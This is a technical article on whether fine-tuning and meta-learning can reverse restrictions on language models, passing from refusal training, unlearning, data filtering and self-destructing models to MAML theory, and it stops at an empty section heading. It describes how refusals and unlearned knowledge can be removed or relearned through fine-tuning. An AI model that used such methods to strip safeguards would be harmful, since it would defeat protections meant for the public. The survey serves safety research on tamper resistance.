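# Can fast adaptation through meta-learning undo restrictions placed on learned models?

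## How models are restricted and how fine-tuning can reverse it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained machine-learning model on new data. For example, a company may fine-tune a general language model on its own documents, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Fine-tuning can also undo restrictions, which are changes a developer makes so that a model will not, or cannot, do a given task. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, remove particular knowledge from them, or try to make chosen tasks hard for them to learn.

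Meta-learning trains a model over many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples and a few training steps, which researchers call few-shot adaptation. This could in principle make restrictions quicker to remove, but researchers have also used meta-learning to build restrictions meant to survive fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning changes

A model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The larger of the two language models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion of them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the training text. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives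 a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly, and then moves every parameter the other way:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters, L is the loss, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The model hardly changes if the learning rate is too small, but steps that are too large overshoot and can destroy what the model had already learned. A tester who tries only one badly chosen learning rate may therefore mistake a fragile restriction for a robust one.

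Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original parameters and ΔΦ has as many entries as the model itself, or 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model tested. The paper's alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, it trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the layer then computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. Choosing a small r greatly reduces the number of trained parameters. A square matrix of side 12,288, the width of GPT-3's layers, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at r = 2 have about 49,000 between them. Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could be enough. On GPT-3, LoRA cut trainable parameters by a factor of up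 to 10,000 and training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and it matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on their benchmarks.

Both methods start from a model that someone else has already paid to train. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but the finished model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Four kinds of restriction

Refusal training is the most familiar way to restrict a model. After the main training run, OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice. This training changes which requests the model answers but leaves its knowledge of the subject in its parameters.

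Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it on hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, with a method they called CUT (its better-known successor is RMU). The method acts on activations, the intermediate values that a layer computes as the model reads a text. They first recorded how the activations differ between a prompt that casts the model as a novice in a subject and one that casts it as an expert. One part of the loss then pushed activations on hazardous text in the novice direction, while another penalized changes to activations on ordinary encyclopedia text. They needed to update only three layers. The training also badly damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

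Li and colleagues tested whether the unlearned knowledge could be recovered. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would force an answer, using just one question from each subject. The search succeeded within 50 steps against the original 34-billion-parameter model, but produced gibberish after 2,500 steps against the unlearned one. Neither test changes the model's parameters, so neither shows whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

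A developer can also leave the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents. The stricter filter dropped everything flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set, while a milder one passed flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. However, a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works much better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than for general tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. OpenAI combined approaches in the gpt-oss models, filtering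 hazardous biosecurity content out of their training data before teaching them to refuse.

Refusal training, unlearning and filtering all concern what a model does as released. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) addresses what happens when somebody trains it further. The goal was a model so hard to fine-tune for one chosen task that an adversary would do just as well starting from scratch. To measure this, the researchers took the best performance an adversary can reach from the released model with n examples and subtracted the best the same adversary can reach from a model with random parameters. If the difference is zero or below, the released model doesn't help the adversary. They demonstrated the method on a very small language model, using professional biographies with the pronouns made neutral. The model was meant to stay good at identifying a person's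 profession but become useless as a starting point for identifying the person's gender.

Some of these restrictions may be easier to reverse by fine-tuning than others. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically lays a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more fine-tuning revives them. If that holds generally, fine-tuning should quickly undo refusal training and any unlearning that hides knowledge without erasing it. Researchers use the term "relearning" for fine-tuning that brings back knowledge or behaviour a restriction had removed. A model that never saw the material has nothing to revive, so the attacker has to find good data and teach the model from scratch. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 building their benchmark, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a hint that data could become the attacker's main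 cost.

### Published weights and fine-tuning services

How much a restriction has to withstand depends on who holds the parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and change it. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access after releasing such a model. Licences and user vetting do not help much once copies circulate. Henderson and colleagues cite Meta's Llama model, which leaked online although Meta had given it only to approved applicants.

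The other setting is a fine-tuning service. The customer sends in training data, and the provider trains and hosts the model without handing over the weights. The provider can screen the data, mix in safety examples or change the training in other ways, test and repair the model afterwards, and close the customer's account. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) sort defences by these stages and observe that any defence applied during or after fine-tuning requires central control. A developer who publishes the weights must therefore build in all the protection before release. Customers can still abuse a fine-tuning service by crafting training data that passes the screening but weakens the safeguards.

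Li and colleagues mainly had in mind a fine-tuning service, where the provider would apply unlearning after a customer fine-tuned the model and before anyone used it. Fine-tuning tests on published weights are harder to pass than this use requires, but they are the right tests for a developer who wants to publish an unlearned model.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its internal safety group concluded that even this copy stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. This case for release depends on the model having little dangerous capability even after its refusals are removed, so it gets harder to make as models improve.

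A developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and if the model is open-weight, no provider is there to notice.

### When a reversal counts as a success

Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with if it complies with unsafe requests more often than before and largely keeps its general ability. Extended to all kinds of restrictions, the first condition becomes that the restricted behaviour returns.

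The second condition, which requires the model to keep its general ability, is there because a model can lose its refusals and its competence together. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that rewording prompts to get past refusals also made models worse at answering. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem with fine-tuning when they dropped the requirement on general ability. Some of the models that scored as most harmful had degraded so much that they might have little practical use. They concede that a real attacker might not need the second condition. Someone with a single narrow purpose may not care that the model has become bad at law or history. The condition is still sensible for experiments, because without it a tester can get a higher harm score with a broken model.

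For harmful answers the common measure is StrongREJECT, which consists of 313 forbidden requests and an automatic grader. The grader is itself a language model. It decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that complies but offers nothing specific or convincing. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared the grader with the median judgement of five people on 1,361 responses. On average it came out 0.01 above the human scores, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases overshot them by 0.48. Early claims based on counting refusals are for this reason hard to trust. The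 measure has a limit of its own, though. Its writers picked requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score is good evidence that a model complies and weak evidence that it could help with anything difficult.

To test for hazardous knowledge, most unlearning papers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues built along with their unlearning method. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Their early version had 4,157 questions; *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, or roughly 3,670 in total. The questions cover material close to truly dangerous detail but leave out the detail itself. As a check, Li and colleagues also tested their models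 on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Accuracy was similar to that on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

General ability is usually measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects from law to physics, or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The results of Li and colleagues, in per cent correct, illustrate the scale. They ran LLMU, an older unlearning method, for comparison.

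| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

A complete reversal of CUT on Zephyr-7B would raise the biology score from 29.3 back to about 65 and keep MMLU near 57. Partial recoveries are harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model that climbs from 29 to the mid-forties may have relearned some biology or may have learned a test-taking trick. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left a stricter set of 868. Papers still report plain accuracy, however. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses the original questions and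 the same Zephyr model, and combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into their root mean square. Li and colleagues also point out that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together.

Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if it lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, their test of general ability, by no more than 10% in relative terms, so a model that started at 40% correct may drop to 36%. This limit is a convention, and raising it to 20% increased the worst harm scores. Using one test for all of general ability was tolerable, because in 79–89% of the cases where MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on their tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding did too.

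### The two roles of meta-learning

The meta-learning methods relevant here have two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one task with a few ordinary gradient steps. The outer loop uses the result to change the starting parameters so that the next adaptation ends better. Whoever writes the outer loop defines "better", and the two uses differ in that definition.

In the original use, a good ending is a low loss on the new task. MAML, the best-known method of this type, looks for starting parameters from which a few steps on any of a family of tasks are enough. Henderson and colleagues kept the loops and reversed the aim for one task. Their inner loop plays an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the task to be blocked. Write θ for the starting parameters and θ₁ to θ_K for the parameters after each of the attacker's K steps. The outer loop then adjusts θ to make

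L_desired(θ) − (1/K) × [L_blocked(θ₁) + … + L_blocked(θ_K)]

as small as possible. The first term keeps the model good at its proper job, and the subtracted terms reward starting points from which the attacker does badly. The simulated attacker improves as well, because the procedure tunes its learning rate and its final prediction layer to make the attack succeed. Later defences for large language models rest on the same idea of rehearsing the attack during training. All of them prepare against a stand-in. The inner loop samples from fine-tuning methods that the defender thought of, and a real attacker is free to use others or to train for longer.

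Meta-learning makes adaptation fast by choosing the starting parameters, but with a downloaded model the developer has already chosen them. An attacker who wanted to use meta-learning in its original role would first have to run the outer loop on a collection of related tasks, a step that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require.

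## How MAML prepares a model to learn from a few examples

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) chooses a model's starting parameters so that a short fine-tuning run on a new task ends with a low loss. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on small neural networks. It is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent. It adds nothing to the model, so anyone can later fine-tune the result in the ordinary way.

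MAML treats whole tasks as its training examples. Most experiments use N-way, K-shot classification. In each task, the model learns from K labelled examples of each of N classes, called the support set, and must then classify other examples from the same classes, called the query set. The classes in the final test never appear during training (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020, *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*). A high score therefore shows that the model can learn new classes, although these usually come from the same collection of images as the old ones.

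### The algorithm

MAML begins with random parameters θ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training family.
2. For each task i, start at θ and take one or more gradient steps on the support set. With a single step, the adapted parameters are θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where α is the inner learning rate.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted model on its query set, which the inner step did not touch.
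4. Add up these losses and change θ so that the total falls: θ ← θ − β∇[L₁(θ₁′) + L₂(θ₂′) + …]. Here β is the outer learning rate, and the gradient is with respect to θ.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and the other steps make up the outer loop. The outer loop uses the adapted parameters only to measure how good a starting point θ was. They are discarded after each round, and the next round starts from the updated θ. After meta-training, adapting the model to a new task requires only step 2.

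The fresh data in step 3 matters because a model can fit five examples perfectly by memorising them. If the outer loop measured the loss on those same five examples, it would favour starting points that make memorising easy. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) compares the split to cross-validation, the standard practice of judging a model on data held back from training.

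The usual alternative is joint training, in which one model learns all the tasks at once. It minimises the sum of the losses Lᵢ(θ) before any adaptation, whereas MAML minimises the sum of the losses Lᵢ(θᵢ′) after adaptation to each task. A good starting point for MAML can therefore perform badly on every task in the family, provided that one or two gradient steps on a task make it perform well on that task.

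### An example with two tasks

Take a model with a single parameter θ and two tasks, whose losses are

L₁(θ) = ½θ²  and  L₂(θ) = ½ · 4(θ − 10)²

The best value for task 1 is 0 and the best value for task 2 is 10. At the same distance from its best value, task 2 has a gradient four times as large as task 1. With α = 0.2, one step covers 20% of the distance to 0 on task 1 and 80% of the distance to 10 on task 2.

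Joint training settles where the two gradients cancel, and solving θ + 4(θ − 10) = 0 gives θ = 8. One step on task 1 then moves θ to 6.4, where the loss is still 20.48. One step on task 2 moves θ from 8 to 9.6, where the loss is 0.32, so the two losses sum to 20.8.

MAML puts the adapted values into the losses before it minimises them. The total becomes

½(0.8θ)² + 2(0.2(θ − 10))² = 0.32θ² + 0.08(θ − 10)²

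and its derivative, 0.64θ + 0.16(θ − 10), is zero at θ = 2.

| Starting point | Summed loss before adaptation | Task 1 after one step | Task 2 after one step | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, θ = 8 | 40 | 20.48 | 0.32 | 20.8 |
| MAML, θ = 2 | 130 | 1.28 | 5.12 | 6.4 |

MAML's starting point is more than three times worse before adaptation but more than three times better after it. The model adapts quickly to Task 2 from almost anywhere, so starting near that task's answer helps little. It adapts slowly to Task 1, so MAML moves the starting point towards Task 1's answer.

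For tasks like these, joint training weights each task by its curvature h, and MAML weights it by h(1 − αh)², where α is the size of the inner step. The weights here are 1 and 4 for joint training but 0.64 and 0.16 for MAML. If α were 0.01 instead, MAML's starting point would be about 7.9, almost the same as joint training's. If α were 0.25, a single step would solve task 2 from any starting point, so MAML's starting point would be 0 and the total loss after adaptation would be zero.

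Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved a more general version for linear regression. They call a task hard if gradient descent converges on it slowly. Joint training lands nearer to the solutions of the easy tasks and MAML nearer to those of the hard ones. If the model has enough data to adapt with, and the gap in difficulty is large but not extreme, then

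(excess loss after joint training) / (excess loss after MAML) ≈ 1 + R²/r

where both losses come after one step of adaptation. R measures how far the centre of the hard tasks' solutions lies from the centre of the easy ones, and r measures how widely the hard tasks' solutions scatter. If R² is ten times r, joint training leaves about eleven times as much excess loss. If the hard tasks' solutions lie far apart, no single starting point is close to all of them and most of the advantage disappears. It also disappears when all tasks are equally hard.

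### The second derivative and the first-order version

The outer loop needs to know how the loss at θ′ changes when θ changes. Since θ′ is itself the result of a gradient step from θ, the chain rule gives an extra factor. For one inner step,

outer gradient = (I − αH) ∇L(θ′)

where ∇L(θ′) is the gradient of the query loss at the adapted parameters and I is the identity matrix. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ. It describes how the inner step would differ if the starting point moved slightly. In the two-task example H is just the curvature, so the factor is 0.8 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2. With several inner steps there is one such factor for each step, and they multiply together.

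The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to write out for any real network. Software can calculate its product with the gradient without writing it out, but this takes an extra pass through the network. The computer must also keep a record of the whole inner loop to differentiate through it. For this reason, Nichol and colleagues consider MAML a poor match for problems that need many gradient steps. A defender who rehearses an attacker's fine-tuning in an inner loop faces the same computing and memory demands.

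First-order MAML leaves out the factor (I − αH) and uses ∇L(θ′) alone. It still evaluates the gradient at the adapted parameters, so it differs from joint training. Finn and colleagues found that this made network computation about 33% faster and hardly affected accuracy in their image experiments. They suggest that second derivatives may be close to zero in networks like theirs, which are almost linear over short distances.

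In the two-task example, first-order MAML settles at θ = 5, where the summed loss after one step is 10, compared with 6.4 for full MAML and 20.8 for joint training. More computation would not close the gap with full MAML, because the approximate gradient is zero at θ = 5. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) proves that first-order MAML, unlike the full method, may fail to reach an exact stationary point (a place where the true gradient is zero) even with large batches of data. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this bias as irreducible. The example exaggerates the problem, though, because α times the curvature is 0.8 for task 2. When that product is small, the factor that first-order MAML omits is close to one, so omitting it has little effect.

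Nichol and colleagues worked out what the first-order version loses when the learning rate is small. Suppose that the inner step uses one batch of data from a task and the outer loss uses another. Let G be the average gradient at the starting point, and let A be half the gradient of the dot product between the two batches' gradients, averaged over tasks. Ignoring terms of order α² and above, the average outer gradients are

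MAML: G − 2αA

First-order MAML: G − αA

Because training moves against the gradient, the G term lowers the average loss, as joint training does, and the A term makes the gradients of the two batches point in more similar directions. When they do, a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other, so the model generalises from the few examples it has seen. First-order MAML keeps half of the A term's effect.

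The same paper introduced Reptile, which is simpler still. It fine-tunes the model on one task for several steps, then moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. With one step per task, Reptile is identical to joint training, but with more steps its update also includes the A term. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) explains that Reptile follows the loss along the whole path of adaptation, while first-order MAML follows only the loss at the end.

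### The original experiments

Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves that differed in height and phase. Each task was to predict a wave from a few of its points. They meta-trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 units to do well after one gradient step on ten points. Given five points from a new wave, it had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one step and 0.35 after ten. A network pretrained on all the waves together and then fine-tuned on the same five points had errors of 2.41 and 2.19. The MAML network could also predict the half of a wave from which it had no points.

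Ordinary pretraining is bound to do badly on this problem because the correct output for a given input differs from wave to wave, so the network learns the average. Nichol and colleagues note that if the phases cover the full circle, the average wave is a flat line at zero. The result shows that MAML can learn the common structure of a family whose members require different outputs for the same input, but it is little evidence about families where ordinary pretraining works well.

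The first image test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Finn and colleagues meta-trained a network with four convolutional layers on 1,200 of the characters and tested it on the rest. When distinguishing five characters, the network reached 98.7% accuracy with one example of each and 99.9% with five examples of each. With twenty characters, it reached 95.8% and 98.9%. Earlier methods had already passed 98% on the five-character task, so there was little room for improvement.

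MiniImagenet, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, was harder. Every task had five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The comparison included matching networks, which classify an image by comparing it with the labelled examples, and a "meta-learner LSTM", a network that learns how to update another network.

| Method | Accuracy with one example per class (%) | Accuracy with five examples per class (%) |
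|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 28.86 | 49.79 |
| Matching networks | 43.56 | 55.31 |
| Meta-learner LSTM | 43.44 | 60.60 |
| First-order MAML | 48.07 | 63.15 |
| MAML | 48.70 | 63.11 |

The difference between the last two rows is well within the margin of error, which was almost two percentage points for one example per class.

Finn and colleagues also applied MAML to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run either forwards or backwards. Its average reward was −51 before adaptation, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. Policies from ordinary pretraining adapted much more slowly on the locomotion tasks, and some did worse than policies that started from random parameters. As with the sine waves, the tasks conflict in joint training, which sometimes rewards running forwards and sometimes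 backwards.

### Rapid learning or feature reuse

The 2017 paper offered two explanations for these results. Meta-training might build internal features that suit the whole family of tasks, so that a small change to the last layer is enough. It might also find parameter values where the loss is very sensitive to change, so that a few gradient steps can greatly change the network's behaviour. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tried to distinguish between these explanations.

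"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" divides the network into a head, which is the final layer, and a body, which is everything before it. The head has to change for each task because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. Rapid learning would mean that the body also changes a lot. After normal MAML training on MiniImagenet, freezing all four convolutional layers of the body during adaptation lowered accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between each layer's activations before and after adaptation was above 0.9 throughout the body and below 0.5 in the head.

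Raghu and colleagues restricted the inner loop to the head during training too, a method they call ANIL (almost no inner loop). It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImagenet, close to full MAML, and its training steps were 1.7 times faster on average. They also discarded the head after training and classified each new image by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples. This version scored 48.0% and 62.2% without fine-tuning.

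How the network learned its features still mattered. Raghu and colleagues ran the same test, with no head and no fine-tuning, on networks trained in other ways. With five examples per class, features from MAML gave 61.5% accuracy, and features from an ordinary classifier of all the training classes gave 54.4%. A network with random parameters reached 43.2%, and one trained jointly across the tasks reached only 34.2%. Joint training fails here because the outputs change meaning from task to task.

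This weakens any comparison of MAML with joint training alone. Collins and colleagues found that MAML reached 81–95% accuracy on hard Omniglot tasks, where the model had to tell apart characters from a single alphabet, while joint training stayed at 45–49%. Much of that gap may exist because joint training is a weak baseline. They cite several studies in which ordinary classifiers, with a separate output for every training class, produced features as good as MAML's. Raghu and colleagues, however, found a seven-point gap between the two, so the evidence is mixed.

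In *BOIL* (2020), Oh, Yoo and colleagues objected that feature reuse depends on the new tasks being similar to the old ones. Their method (body only update in inner loop) reverses ANIL by freezing the head during adaptation, so the network can learn a task only by changing its features. They compared it with MAML on MiniImagenet and two specialised datasets, Cars and CUB (birds). The figures below are accuracies in per cent with five classes and five examples of each.

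| Meta-training images | Test images | MAML | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet | MiniImagenet | 61.75 | 66.45 |
| Cars | MiniImagenet | 30.64 | 44.51 |
| Cars | Cars | 53.23 | 75.18 |
| MiniImagenet | Cars | 44.56 | 50.64 |
| CUB (birds) | Cars | 41.24 | 47.30 |

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than MAML, but report that BOIL still outperformed MAML when each method had its own best settings. *Meta-ticket* (2022) also concludes from the cross-domain results that feature reuse may be a poor strategy for unfamiliar tasks.

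These findings are compatible. Raghu and colleagues tested new classes from a familiar collection, where the existing features were good enough, and they suggested trying more varied datasets. Even in BOIL, the lower and middle layers change little during adaptation, and the large changes happen in the upper part of the body. Networks seem to reuse the features that fit a new task and to perform better when they can change the others.

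Feature reuse also does not explain why one gradient step from a MAML starting point changes the model so much. *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (Arnold, Iqbal and Sha, 2021) gives an example with almost no features. Each task is to learn the slope of a line through the origin, and the slopes average zero across tasks. For a model with one parameter, y = cx, the best starting point is c = 0. If α is 0.01 and the new slope is 3, one step moves c only to 0.03.

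The model can also be written as y = abx, which represents exactly the same lines. In this form, however, MAML has a solution at a = 1/√α = 10 and b = 0. The gradient for b is proportional to a, so for a line with slope 3, one step moves b to 0.01 × 10 × 3 = 0.3. The model's slope is then 10 × 0.3 = 3. The extra parameter only makes the step the right length and holds no information about any particular line.

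Arnold and colleagues think that the upper layers of a deep network do something similar for the layers below. To test this, they trained a separate network to transform the gradients of a small image classifier with two convolutional layers. The classifier's accuracy on Omniglot rose from 66.6% to 96.6%, although the classifier itself was no larger. The benefit shrank in deeper networks, as one would expect if their upper layers already did this.

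### What this implies for restrictions

None of the papers in this dispute discusses restrictions on models, so any conclusion about restrictions is an inference. The most direct inference is that suppressing an ability differs from never teaching it. An attacker who fine-tunes a model trained to refuse can reuse the features behind the refused answers, much as ANIL does, and has to change only how the model uses them. This fits the "wrapper" finding by Jain and colleagues.

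A model that was never trained on the relevant material has fewer features to reuse, so learning the task should take more data and more steps. The network trained only on cars is a rough analogy. With five examples per class, it correctly identified other objects only 31% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. But a model can still have some useful features without the relevant material. A language model trained without any text on dangerous pathogens has still learned to read scientific prose and probably knows a good deal of ordinary biology.

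Unlearning might destroy a model's features or only disconnect them from the output. Li and colleagues' simple classifiers scored near chance, which is some evidence that it destroys them, but a few training steps might still reconnect features that such classifiers miss. The results of the feature-reuse studies can't be used to predict how fast a large language model would recover, because the networks they tested are far too small and simple.

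Feature reuse also suggests that an attacker may have little need for MAML. If MAML mainly produces good features, a large pretrained model already has many of them, and ordinary fine-tuning can use them directly. The two-task example suggests a possible exception, because MAML helps most with tasks that a model adapts to slowly, and a defender makes a model tamper-resistant by deliberately slowing its adaptation to some task. In principle, MAML's outer loop could move such a model to parameters from which it can easily learn the blocked task. But the attacker would need data from the blocked task or closely related tasks, and could use the same data for ordinary fine-tuning.

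In the straight-line example, a defender might set a to 0.1 instead of 10. The same gradient step would then change the slope from 0 to only 0.0003. This would slow an attacker who keeps the same learning rate, but one who raises it to 100 would reach the right slope in one step.

### Where the benefit shrinks

MAML has to train on a family of related tasks before the new task arrives. Online variants let the tasks come one after another, and probabilistic variants represent uncertainty about how to interpret a few examples, but both still learn from earlier tasks. Thousands of tasks are easy to generate for handwritten characters or sine waves, but a restricted ability often covers a single narrow subject, and it isn't obvious which other tasks are related to it.

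The family of training tasks also has to resemble the new task. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, meta-training on Cars instead of MiniImagenet halved MAML's accuracy on MiniImagenet. Meta-training on tieredImageNet gave 65.22% accuracy, slightly more than meta-training on MiniImagenet. MiniImagenet and tieredImageNet are both subsets of ImageNet, so their tasks are similar.

A suitable family of training tasks can still contain too few of the kind the model will be tested on. Collins and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their hard tasks had twenty classes with one example each, and their easy tasks had two classes with ten examples each. When half of the training tasks were hard, MAML scored 17.9% on new hard tasks and joint training scored 8.6%. When only 1% were hard, the scores were 11.8% and 8.2%. Guessing would have scored 5%.

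## Online and probabilistic variants, and whether anyone has used them to undo a restriction

Online meta-learning improves a model's starting point as tasks arrive one after another, while probabilistic versions of MAML produce several models from the same few examples. Someone could in principle use either to undo restrictions, but almost all published work applying meta-learning to restricted models is about defence.

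### Learning from tasks that arrive in sequence

*Online Meta-Learning* (Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2019) divides learning into rounds. In round t, the learner sets its starting parameters θₜ without knowing what the task will be. It then receives some data from the task and takes a gradient step to get the adapted parameters Uₜ(θₜ) = θₜ − α∇Lₜ(θₜ). Its loss for the round is Lₜ(Uₜ(θₜ)), measured over the whole task, not only the data it adapted to. The tasks do not have to come from a fixed family.

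Their algorithm, follow the meta leader, sets the next starting point to the one that would have adapted best to every task so far:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises L₁(U₁(θ)) + L₂(U₂(θ)) + … + Lₜ(Uₜ(θ))

An older algorithm, follow the leader, minimises L₁(θ) + … + Lₜ(θ) instead, so it in effect repeats joint training in every round. After the two tasks in the earlier worked example, follow the leader would choose θ = 8, while follow the meta leader would choose θ = 2.

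Regret measures how much the learner lost by not knowing the tasks in advance. Over T rounds it is

[L₁(U₁(θ₁)) + … + L_T(U_T(θ_T))] − min over θ of [L₁(U₁(θ)) + … + L_T(U_T(θ))]

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single starting point in hindsight, which may also adapt to each task. Suppose the learner in the worked example starts at 0 and meets task 1 first. Its loss is zero, and it stays at 0 for the next round. On task 2, one step moves θ from 0 to 8, and the loss is 8. The best single start for both tasks was 2, with a total loss of 6.4, so the regret is 8 − 6.4 = 1.6.

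Finn and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than the order of (32G²/μ) log T under four conditions:

- Each loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least μ and has a single lowest point.
- The length of its gradient never exceeds G.
- Per unit of movement in the parameters, the gradient changes by at most β and the Hessian by at most ρ.
- The inner step size α is no larger than 1/(2β) or μ/(8ρG), whichever is smaller.

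Together these conditions keep the loss after adaptation strongly convex, with a curvature of at least μ/8. A known result for follow the leader limits regret to the order of (4G²/curvature) log T, and substituting μ/8 for the curvature gives the factor of 32. The limit on α prevents adaptation from flattening the loss. In the worked example, a step size of 0.25 would make task 2's loss after adaptation zero everywhere, so it would have no single lowest point.

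When the number of tasks T rises from 100 to 10,000, log T only doubles, so the bound on the average regret per task falls to one-fiftieth of its earlier value. However, regret compares the learner only with the best single starting point. If the tasks have little in common, no starting point adapts well to all of them, so a learner can have low regret and still adapt badly.

The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not cover them. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues argue in *No-Regret Non-Convex Online Meta-Learning* (2019) that no efficient algorithm can guarantee the same kind of regret bound for non-convex losses in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They use a weaker measure called local regret. In each round, they average the most recent losses and compute the squared length of that average's gradient at the current parameters. Local regret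 is the sum of these squares over all rounds. A low value means that the average of recent losses is usually nearly flat around the learner's parameters, though the losses there may still be high. They describe their bound as logarithmic, but the formula in their theorem grows with the square of the logarithm.

Finn and colleagues tested a practical version on neural networks. It stores the data from all past tasks and repeatedly picks one of those tasks at random for a MAML update. One test used handwritten digits with seven background colours, two sizes and four rotations, which made 56 tasks of 900 images each. As the network saw more tasks, it needed fewer images to reach 90% accuracy on a new one. It learned faster and ended up more accurate than a network trained jointly on the earlier tasks and then fine-tuned on the new one.

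In another test, with 90 tasks, a network had to work out the position and angle of an object on a table from a picture. Follow the meta leader learned many of the tasks from only ten examples. Fine-tuning after joint training did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. Finn and colleagues suggest that a model not trained to adapt well can overfit during fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-100 photographs, follow the meta leader learned each five-class task from much less data than a network trained from scratch, but the two were about equally accurate after 2,000 examples. A version that adapted only the last layer could not do well on all the tasks. This is a counterexample to Raghu and colleagues' finding that adapting the last layer is nearly enough, although these tasks had far more data than the usual one or five examples per class.

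Storing the data from every task makes the computation grow with each new one, and keeping all the old data may be impractical. Finn and colleagues handled nearly 100 tasks without much difficulty and left more efficient versions to later work.

### Several models from the same examples

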